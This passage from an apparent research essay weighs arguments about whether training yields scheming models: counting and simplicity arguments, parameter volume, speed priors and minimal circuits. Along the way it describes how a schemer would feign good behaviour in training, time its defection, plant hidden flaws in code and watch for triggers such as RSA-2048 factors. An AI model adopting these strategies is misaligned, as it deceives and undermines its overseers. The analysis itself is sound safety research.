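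Belrose and Pope say that goal realism led the philosopher Jerry Fodor to attack the theory of natural selection. Fodor argued that where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots eat equally well, so selection cannot determine which one the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no such precise aim. Evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

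That answer is less reassuring for a deployed model, which can meet situations very different from any in its training, than for a frog, which may rarely see a black dot that isn't a fly. The toy policies behave differently in those situations, whether or not we say they have different goals. The simplicity argument therefore doesn't need a goal slot if it compares the lengths of whole policies.

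In this form, the argument requires the whole model to be short, so a short goal helps only if it makes the whole model shorter. This could change the result, because a planner specialised for the intended goal might be shorter than a general one that can also pursue a long-term goal and reason about training. The shortest program that behaves well in training might also contain no explicit goal or search procedure, in which case K(goal) would not be the length of any part of it.

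### One policy, many goals

Even if a system pursues a goal, its behaviour does not determine how to separate the goal from the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this while studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation cannot help.

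Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. A machine that tried to serve the agent's unknown goal would also have no safe choice, because for any policy it chose, there is a reward function under which it would fall short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

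Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest compatible pair does not solve this problem. They use three "degenerate" pairs and a fourth that reverses the intended goal. The table applies all four to an agent that collects gold coins but sometimes misses one.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Interpretation of the coin collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the intended pair | Plans fairly well | Positive for coins | It wants coins and makes mistakes |
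| (p_π, 0) | Returns π for any reward | Always zero | It wants nothing and simply makes these moves |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | It wants to make exactly these moves and never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | It dislikes each of its moves and always chooses the worst |
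| (−p, −R) | Does what p would do for the opposite reward | Negative for coins | It wants to avoid coins but plans so badly that it collects them |

The degenerate pairs are simple for the following reason. Applying the planner of any compatible pair to its reward produces π, which means that

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

for some small constant c₁. It also takes only a few lines of code to build a degenerate pair from π, so that, for example,

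K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

So no compatible pair, including the intended one, is more than c₁ + c₂ bits shorter than the degenerate pair. The pair (−p, −R) differs from the intended one by two minus signs, so the two are nearly equal in length. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the constants are small.

They also argue, though they do not prove, that the intended pair for a human is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how irrational the person is and in what ways. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify how much of this is bias. The policy does not determine this, since people from different cultures disagree about what is rational,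 and even one person's judgment varies between occasions.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other complexity measures, with similar results. Counting running time does not rule out the pair with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity also allows that pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy one.

The result also applies to a network's policy. One could use the zero-reward pair and say that all four toy policies have goals of almost no length, or use the greedy pair and count each whole policy as its goal. The proxy goal's 25 bits and the intended goal's 40 bits are meaningful only because the example fixes a shared planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about planners and rewards that observation cannot supply. They think people must share many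 of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

Looking inside a system can provide evidence about its goal that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. If she wants money, she may judge from her cards that she will probably win, and call. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may judge from his confidence that she will probably lose, and also call. One could tell from her algorithm which goal she had, if one knew what its variables stood for. The variables in a neural network have no names, so researchers have to establish what they represent before they can identify a goal from them.

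### Measuring goals from behaviour

Other researchers make an assumption about the planner and then measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" has a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and usually takes the best action according to it. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

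P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible utility functions, and M_device is the same average over possible rules. Each utility function or rule can be weighted by 2^−length, where length is the length of its description. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to classify as an agent because describing it as a device would take a long list of network weights, while the goal "win at Go" is short.

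Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon but needed only 36, because it was unlikely to reach that balloon by accident. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The method classified it as a device if agents were assumed to keep a single goal, but as an agent if they could occasionally switch. A policy like the trigger policy could therefore seem to have no goal if the hypotheses did not include agents that switch.

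The toy policies all take the same actions on the training data, so on that data the method would rank their goals by prior weight alone. Using it to rank the goals of a real network would require a list of candidate goals, a way to calculate what a competent agent would do to achieve each, and observations of the network in situations where those goals require different actions.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Given a utility function U, they consider policies that choose action a in state s with probability

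π_β(a | s) proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is, roughly, the utility to expect after taking that action. The number β measures rationality. At zero the policy acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy for U. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the value of β that best predicts the observed policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

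The sum runs over all the policy's decisions, |A| is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the policy acts.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. Its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because reversing the sign of the utility function leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than random ones, which would distinguish these last two mice.

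They also tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because the agent was now more likely to succeed by accident. However, the score stayed high when the program searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower proxy goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward it had maximised.

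A theorem about MEG suggests a difficulty with schemers. If a decision can affect a later outcome only through an earlier variable, the policy's MEG score for the earlier variable is at least as high as for the later outcome. Suppose a schemer's behaviour in training affects its future power only through its training score. Its MEG score for the training score would then be at least as high as for power, so the schemer could look like a reward-seeker.

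MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG's results depend heavily on which variables one measures. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so applying MEG to the text a language model writes would reveal little. A more useful test would measure outcomes beyond the text, in an environment that affects them, but this may take too much computation in complex settings. MEG also does not penalise complicated goals, so ranking goals by simplicity would need a separate estimate of K(g | w). MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions of a network's hidden states, which would add internal information to the evidence from behaviour.

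*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of drawing policies at random, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies than the other. A policy's score is the ratio

G(π) = P_more(π) / P_less(π),

where the two terms are the probabilities of drawing π by the more and the less goal-directed method. A high ratio is evidence that the policy pursues some goal, but it does not identify the goal, so ranking particular goals would need a further step.

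Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed measures that include the length of the goal. Write U(π) for the utility that policy π achieves, and let π′ be a policy drawn at random. Then

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π on U, g(π | U) is 10 bits. Kosoy makes the probability that U is the agent's goal proportional to 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)). A goal with a long description is therefore plausible only if the policy is exceptionally good at achieving it.

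This rule deals with the degenerate pairs. Suppose the random policies come from a simplicity prior, and consider a utility function that rewards only exact imitation of π. Roughly one random policy in 2^K(π) matches π, so g is about K(π). The utility function must describe π, so K(U) is also about K(π), and the two cancel. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well and g is zero. If U is the negative of a goal that π pursues well, nearly all random policies score at least as high on U as π does, so g is again close to zero. The rule avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that an agent achieves its own goal better than chance, which is a normative assumption in their sense.

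Another problem arises if running time is unlimited. "Find the best policy for U in this environment" is a short program, so good policies for a simple goal are not very rare under a simplicity prior. As a result, g cannot exceed K(U) by much more than the length of a description of the environment, however skilled the policy seems. Kosoy's version for agents with limited resources therefore also counts running time, memory and the computation needed to produce the policy.

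Applying Kosoy's measure to a real network would require estimating K(U) and modeling the world well enough to predict how random policies would perform. It would also require knowing what the network does outside training, because g is the same for all four toy policies on the training inputs.

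## Counting arguments and what they count

Kosoy's measure depends on how many randomly drawn policies do as well as the one under study. The *counting argument* for scheming counts goals instead. Few goals lead a model to behave well in training for its own sake, but almost any long-term goal can lead it to behave well as a means to gaining power later. The models that get high reward therefore include "more" schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

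Carlsmith's statement of the argument puts reward-seekers and models with proxy goals in the same group as aligned models, because the goals of all three have to stay close to what training rewards. The argument therefore predicts scheming in particular, not just misalignment.

Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment illustrates the counting argument with three religious figures. Jesus Christ, who wants what God wants, stands for the internally aligned model. Martin Luther, who wants to follow the Bible, stands for the corrigibly aligned model, and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment, stands for the deceptively aligned model. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, but several Luthers, because different copies and readings of the Bible would serve equally well, and a vast number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. Mark Xu reaches a similar conclusion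 with a different argument. He argues that a powerful model pursues many things as means and few as ends, so most models that pursue any given objective probably pursue it as a means.

### Why a count needs a measure

Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but people build cars without difficulty because they don't arrange the parts at random. The counting argument partly accounts for this because it covers only models that already get high reward. But to conclude that a type of goal is more likely because more of these models have it, one must still assume that training is about equally likely to select any one of them.

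Carlsmith doubts this assumption. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob ate out last night. If Bob chooses restaurants at random, he probably ate Chinese food, but if he much prefers Mexican food, the number of each kind of restaurant hardly matters. Training might likewise favor one class of models over another. As an illustration, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. This shows that training could overcome such odds, but it gives no reason to expect that it would.

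He calls the direct inference from numbers to probabilities the *strict* counting argument and does not rely on it. He finds the *hazy* version more persuasive. On this version, there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

Goals also cannot be counted as restaurants can, because there are infinitely many of them. One needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals, and different measures give different answers. Bertrand's paradox is a standard example. It concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one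 picks a random point on a random radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The answers differ because each method gives equal weight to a different set of possibilities.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour some, is invalid. It works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Applied to the angles at which a die could come to rest, it would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner. Carlsmith replied that people still need some way to reason about cases where nobody has designed the randomness. Someone who wakes up in one of a thousand white rooms will not be confident that it is room 734, and Belrose and Pope do not say what rule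 should replace indifference there.

### Counting programs gives the simplicity prior

Counting programs instead of goals leads back to description length. Take every string of N bits and run each one on a machine that reads from the left, stops reading when it has a complete program, and ignores the rest. If the working part of a program is L bits long, the remaining N − L bits can have any values. The number of strings that run this program is therefore

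2^(N−L),

and its share of all 2^N strings is 2^(N−L) / 2^N = 2^−L. A count that treats all strings equally thus gives each program exactly the weight it has under the simplicity prior. The ignored bits act like comments in computer code, and short programs leave more room for them.

The table applies this to the four toy policies, using 100-bit strings. It also shows the result of counting each policy once.

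| Policy | Added length | Share if each policy counts once | Padded programs | Share of padded programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 20 bits | 25 per cent | 2⁸⁰ | about 97 per cent |
| Proxy | 25 bits | 25 per cent | 2⁷⁵ | about 3 per cent |
| Direct | 40 bits | 25 per cent | 2⁶⁰ | about 1 in a million |
| Trigger | 90 bits | 25 per cent | 2¹⁰ | about 1 in 10²¹ |

The number of different schemers matters too. Each extra bit halves the weight of a single goal, so a thousand schemers with 30-bit goals count for about as much as one schemer with a 20-bit goal. But each extra bit can also double the number of goals available, so a class with many fairly long goals may have as much total weight as a class with one short goal. The same is true of proxies, since there can be many of them.

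A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes the link between the two arguments differently. The string "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "the goal is" and reads its goal from whatever random bits come next, it has a short working part and an arbitrary goal. Leaving the goal unspecified both shortens the working part and allows many possible goals.

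Counting programs therefore favours schemers under the same conditions as the description-length argument. Both depend on the choice of programming language and assume that a schemer's extra reasoning takes few bits, so the count should not be treated as additional evidence. Carlsmith prefers to keep the counting argument separate from claims about simplicity, but the argument then needs another measure, which the hazy version does not provide.

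### The objection from overfitting

A model *overfits* when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope argue that if counting arguments worked, they would show that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are "more" functions that overfit, so by that reasoning training should find one of them.

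Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. A function picked at random from these would have roughly a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting at least half of the other problems right. The real network nevertheless generalised to new problems. Wider networks also usually generalise better in practice, although the count implies that they should generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

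Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on a test, as shown by experiments from Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, they got networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on a test. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on the test, although many nearby settings of the weights fitted the training data and scored below 53 per cent. Carlsmith mentions a related phenomenon, in which some networks first fit their training data perfectly while doing badly on a test, then improve on the test as training continues, so something other than fit to the training data must be guiding them.

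Belrose and Pope consider one way to save the counting argument about schemers while rejecting the one about overfitting. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility, only to variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explained its behaviour, one could assign equal probabilities to goals without doing the same for input-output functions. Belrose and Pope reply that networks have no separate goal slot. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

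Carlsmith responded that overfitting would have been a reasonable worry before anyone had run the experiments, and that the experiments settle only whether networks overfit. In terms of his restaurant example, suppose Bob went golfing last week although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. That suggests he likes golf but gives little evidence about where he eats. To draw a conclusion about schemers, one has to identify the property that training favors when it avoids overfitting and then show that schemers lack it. If training favors simple functions, the simplicity argument for schemers applies again.

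### Functions, programs and weights

Hubinger's main reply was that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count the programs that implement them. Different programs can implement the same function, and the function with the most programs need not belong to the largest group of functions. Hubinger agreed that counting arguments over functions are invalid, and said that the arguments for deceptive alignment had always been about the ways of implementing functions.

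In the addition example, an answer between 0 and 19,998 takes about 14.3 bits to record, so a program that memorises all 992 training answers needs at least 14,000 bits for them. Suppose a program that adds takes 200 bits. Its padded versions then outnumber those of all the memorising programs together by about 2^13,800 to one. This ratio doesn't depend on how many ways the memorising programs could answer new problems, because the count already includes every setting of their remaining bits. Counting programs thus correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

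The same calculation rebuts a parody of the simplicity argument in Belrose and Pope's essay, which suggests that an overfitting network could be simpler than one that generalises because it could give the same answer to every new problem. The program would still need to store the training answers, which make up most of its length.

Rare exceptions are harder to rule out. Some programs add correctly except on one problem outside the training set. There are about 2 × 10¹², or 2⁴¹, ways to choose the problem and a wrong answer to it, so specifying one takes about 41 bits. If the instruction to make an exception takes another 10 bits, each such program has 2⁻⁵¹ times the weight of plain addition, and all 2⁴¹ of them together have 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its weight. The number of possible exceptions cancels out the 41 bits needed to specify one, so only the 10-bit instruction reduces their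 combined weight. Each of these programs gets 99,999,999 problems out of 100 million right, so an ordinary test would almost never detect the exception.

The trigger policy has this form. A schemer also passes a held-out test, but it does so by working out the expected answer. When networks do well on held-out data, that is good evidence against wholesale overfitting but weak evidence about whether they have learned either policy, because a test drawn from the same source as the training data contains few of the cases where either policy's behaviour would change.

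Belrose objects to replacing functions with programs. Training adjusts the weights of one fixed calculation, whose structure, size and running time stay the same, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Results about Turing machines, the idealised computers used in the theory of description length, therefore need not apply. Belrose accepts that networks are biased towards functions that are "simple" in some sense, but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

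Hubinger answered that the program formalism was meant to check the form of the reasoning, not to model networks accurately, and that it gets them badly wrong in some respects. Hubinger thought counting settings of the weights would be better, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. This concession weakens the count in the talk. An aligned model has many settings of the weights, not one, because exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 such rearrangements, more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. A schemer's network has similar symmetries, so the comparison depends on all the other ways to implement each model.

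Another participant in the debate offered a version of the counting argument that counts quantities inside the network. To perform well, a network may need to compute only one quantity that closely tracks reward, but it needs to make many predictions about the more distant future. If training turned one of these quantities into the model's goal more or less at random, the goal would be more likely to be a long-range one. This version assumes that the model has a goal slot. The same participant pointed out that it could also fail if many internal quantities track reward closely.

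### Parameter volume

The *parameter volume* of a function f is the share of all weight settings that implement it. The natural measure to use is the distribution from which training draws the starting weights, so the volume P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights happens to compute f. If one keeps drawing random networks and discards all those that make a mistake on the training set S, the probability of ending up with f is

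P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

when f fits the training data, and zero otherwise. Here P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. Functions that overfit may be far more numerous than functions that generalise and still have less volume in total.

Nobody trains networks by random drawing, which would take far too long, so the formula matters only if gradient descent is biased towards similar functions. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Hubinger cites as evidence of low path dependence. They trained standard networks many times from different random starts, until each made no errors on the training set, and recorded how often training arrived at each function. They treated two networks as having the same function if they gave the same labels to every item in a test set. They then compared these frequencies with estimates of P(f | S) made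 using Gaussian processes, a statistical approximation to very wide networks. The tasks were ordinary classification problems, such as recognising handwritten digits and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

A tiny fraction of functions had nearly all the probability under random drawing, and gradient descent mostly found functions from that fraction. Even within it, functions with more volume tended to turn up more often. Mingard and colleagues treat the remaining differences between SGD and random drawing as second-order effects.

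In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues changed the prior to see whether the results of training changed with it. They trained networks to learn functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The networks differed in how widely their starting weights were spread. Random networks mostly compute simple functions when the spread is moderate, but this preference is much weaker when the spread is very wide. The networks with the weaker preference generalised much worse, and the researchers traced the difference to the priors. They also grouped functions by complexity and multiplied each group's prior by the likelihood of its fitting the data. This predicted the main trends in what SGD found as the target function and the size of the training set varied.

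That experiment bears directly on the dispute about overfitting. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, which favours complicated functions in every network. Networks avoid overfitting when the volume of each function falls quickly enough with complexity to outweigh this growth. Otherwise they overfit, roughly as in Belrose and Pope's parody.

Singular learning theory, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues applied to alignment in 2025, gives a related account of volume. The region of weight settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ measures the solution's complexity. With ε = 0.001, a solution whose λ is lower by 10 has about 10³⁰ times as much volume, ignoring constant factors. A modest difference in λ can therefore produce odds as extreme as those in the program count.

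None of this yet shows whether training is more likely to produce schemers than other models. Mingard and colleagues identified functions by their labels on a test set, so a direct policy and a scheming policy would have counted as the same function unless the test set included a case where the schemer defects. Comparing the two would require the volume of all the networks that behave well in training and pursue a long-term goal elsewhere, which no known method can estimate. The experiments also began from random weights, whereas a large language model usually gets its final goals in later stages of training, which start from weights that already store many concepts. The relevant volumes there may be very different.

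### The Levin-type bound

One might hope to infer the volumes from description length. Mingard has appealed to a theoretical result that Carlsmith calls the Levin bound, which says that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c does not depend on f. If it is a tight constraint, complex functions must have small volumes.

Carlsmith worries, based on a sketch of the proof, that the bound is nearly empty. Given any probability distribution, one can construct a code that labels an outcome of probability P with about −log₂ P bits, so likely outcomes get short labels. A program that contains a description of the network and its starting distribution can then specify a function by its label, so functions with large volumes have short programs. But the same argument works for any distribution that a program can compute, including one that favours functions most people would consider messy. "Simple" may then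 mean little more than "likely under this distribution", which is the trivial simplicity that Carlsmith warns against elsewhere. Carlsmith reports that Mingard considers the result non-trivial, but says that he himself does not yet understand why.

The constant c includes the number of bits needed to describe the network and its starting distribution, so the bound is tighter when that description is short and looser when the distribution is messy. Standard architectures with random weights have fairly short descriptions, so they cannot give a large volume to a function that needs millions of bits. However, as with the choice of programming language, a constant of a few hundred bits would outweigh a difference of 20 bits.

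The bound is also only an upper limit, so it allows an arbitrarily small volume even for a function with a very short program, such as "output 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1". For the toy policies, the limit is 2²⁰ times higher for the scheming policy than for the direct policy, but the direct policy could still have the larger volume if networks can implement it in more ways. Carlsmith gives more weight to experiments in which random networks computed simpler functions more often, with simplicity measured by how much a compression method can shorten the list of outputs.

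## Running time and circuit size

Description length and parameter volume don't measure how much computation a policy does when it runs. A *speed prior*, which is a preference for policies that need less computation, counts against schemers, whereas the other two measures favour them. A schemer needs more computation because, in each episode, it must first work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and then what good behaviour is, while a model with the intended goal can start on its task at once.

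In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger calls speed the one respect in which deceptively aligned models "just lose out". They need at least a couple of extra steps of reasoning, whereas a corrigibly aligned model needs only a little time to find what its pointer refers to. Hubinger sees some hope in this, but not much, because he expects selecting for speed would produce worse models.

### The schemer's extra reasoning

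Carlsmith thinks deciding to cooperate probably takes little computation. A capable model only has to notice that it can serve its own goal better by avoiding modification now and gaining power later. Checking whether the time has come to stop cooperating is harder. Carlsmith compares it to deciding when to start a coup in a surveillance state whose police control much of what the plotters see and keep trying to trick them into acting. A schemer that waits too long gives its developers time to get alignment under control. If it spends too much effort on checking, it has less left for the task and may lose reward.

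A schemer may also sabotage its developers' work during training, for example by putting hidden flaws in the code it writes. Sabotage is optional, but it takes a lot of computation because the schemer has to avoid getting caught each time. Similarly, a murderer has to invent a story about the night of the murder and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect only has to remember what he did.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to cooperate. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model does nothing towards the task until it has finished them, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He estimates that a simpler goal could save a schemer at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore guesses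 that the extra running time outweighs the saving in simplicity.

The two percentages are shares of different things, so the comparison also depends on how much a network gains from slightly more computation or slightly more parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and it may not apply to a network that can reason about cooperation and work on the task in parallel. He also thinks both differences could easily be smaller than the effects of ordinary choices, such as when developers stop training.

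### Scores by time alone

Converting running times into odds requires a rule for how quickly a policy's weight falls as its running time grows. The table uses two rules. One makes the weight inversely proportional to running time, and the other halves the weight each time running time increases by 1% of the direct policy's running time.

| Policy | Running time | Weight if inversely proportional | Weight if halved per extra hundredth |
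|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1/2 |
| Scheming | 4 | 1/4 | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

Both rules give the same order, with the scheming policy last instead of first. But the direct and proxy policies tie, so a preference for speed doesn't make the intended goal more likely than a proxy. It also penalizes the trigger policy only slightly, though that policy was by far the least probable of the four under description length.

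*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) describes two deceptive designs much like these. The slow design stores only a simple goal and works out its strategy and what the training environment rewards in every episode. The fast design acts on a good proxy for the training objective unless it finds a sign that could not appear in training, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The time taken to check for this sign is all that makes the fast design slower than an honest model.

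Carlsmith's estimate of a 0.1 per cent overhead would give the scheming policy a running time of about 1.001 instead of 4, making it faster than the trigger policy. However, that estimate leaves out the search for opportunities to defect. If the schemer also ran the trigger policy's check on each input, its running time would be 1.011 and it would again come last, though by too small a margin to support much confidence about what training would produce.

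### Total computation, depth and circuit size

A policy can be fast by one measure of running time and slow by another. *Total computation* is the number of operations it performs on an input. *Sequential depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous one's result. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Adding them one at a time creates a chain of 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, creates a chain of only 10.

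*Circuit size* is the number of elementary operations in a computation when every step is laid out separately. A program can perform 1,023 additions by repeating one instruction, but a circuit needs 1,023 adders. A table that lists the right action for every possible input is fast, because the policy only looks up one entry, but it needs a very large circuit, because the circuit has to contain every entry.

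The scheming policy's disadvantage is least certain when complexity is measured by sequential depth. If one part of a network can compute the reason to cooperate while another part starts on the task, the longest chain of sequential steps may hardly grow. Computing what the developers want is harder to do in parallel with the task, because the plan depends on the answer.

The scheming policy does worse under circuit size than under description length because a circuit needs a separate copy of the planner for each use. A program can call the same planner once to decide whether to cooperate and again to choose an action, and the second call adds almost nothing to its length. If all of the scheming policy's running time came from repeated use of the planner, its circuit would be about four times as large as the direct policy's.

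The trigger policy's circuit could also be much larger than we would expect from its running time. The parts that pursue the long-term goal count towards circuit size even if they stay idle throughout training. If both goals can use the same planner, the trigger policy only adds the second goal and the switch to the direct policy's circuit. If the long-term goal needs its own planner, the circuit could be nearly twice as large as the direct policy's.

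### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Christiano used "daemon" to mean a system that has its own goal, predicts well because this serves that goal, and might stop when conditions change. He was fairly convinced that program-length priors produce daemons because they don't limit computation, but he suspected that selecting only for efficiency would not produce them.

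His intuition was that any daemon contains removable parts. If it has to work out the answer to "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could "skip straight to the answer 'yes'" and solve the problem equally well. The smaller circuit also couldn't reach a different answer later. This is the purest form of the speed argument, since a circuit with even one unnecessary gate is not the smallest.

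Christiano's intuition is harder to prove than it looks. The natural method is to show how to construct a smaller circuit from any daemon. But the daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate might be entangled with its useful work, and in the extreme case the circuit might be cryptographically scrambled, so that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, so this obstacle rules out this kind of proof but doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

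Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The argument concerns tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", where the training data are part of the input. The smallest circuit that solves a large set of such tasks may run a learning algorithm to find a policy that fits the data, then run that policy. Although the circuit is the smallest for the whole set, the policy it finds need not be the smallest for its task. If the learning algorithm is biased toward short programs, it might find a schemer.

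The formal version combines many tasks into one. Let M be the smallest circuit whose average performance on tasks T₁ to T_k is at least b. Now define a single task T that begins by picking one of the k tasks at random and then stays within it. For any policy π,

performance of π on T = (1/k) × the sum of its performances on T₁ to T_k.

A circuit therefore scores at least b on T exactly when it averages at least b on the original set, and M is the smallest such circuit. If M finds and runs a deceptive policy on even one of the original tasks, it also behaves deceptively somewhere in T, so T is a single task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

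The derivation is valid, but a commenter noticed that it uses no facts about deception or learning. The same steps would work if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property, such as "outputs the number 7". The proof shows that the question about a set of tasks is equivalent to the question about a single task. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general than it looked, and said that the discussion of learning algorithms was meant to make the assumptions plausible. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a smallest circuit would contain a learning algorithm, and whether that algorithm would sometimes find a schemer.

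Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would contain a learning algorithm. People use machine learning because they cannot write a program that recognises images directly, but such a program would be faster if they had it. By Christiano's reasoning, the smallest circuit should leave out the search and contain its result. If there were several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

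Hubinger answers that stored solutions become too large as the number of tasks grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stored policy takes 100,000 gates and a general learning algorithm takes a billion. Storing policies takes fewer gates when there are fewer than 10,000 tasks, and learning takes fewer when there are more than that. His example is minimizing an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he would be surprised if any method were much faster than something like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table of answers could not cover an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good direct rules.

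Hubinger has the stronger argument when the inputs contain data that nobody could have anticipated, since the circuit cannot store a result that depends on that data. His other assumption is weaker. The circuit must include enough gates to run whatever policy its search finds, so selecting for small circuits does somewhat favor inner policies that need fewer gates. But a circuit has the same size for every task. If it needs a million gates to run the inner policy on the hardest task, it can use all of them on an easy task too, so a slow, scheming policy that fits within a million gates does not make the circuit larger.

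Even if Hubinger is right, the outer circuit need not be the daemon that Christiano described. It may only search for policies that solve the tasks it receives, in which case the danger comes from the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this a problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and suggests looking for a training objective that would make the inner search favour small circuits too.

### Whether training charges for time

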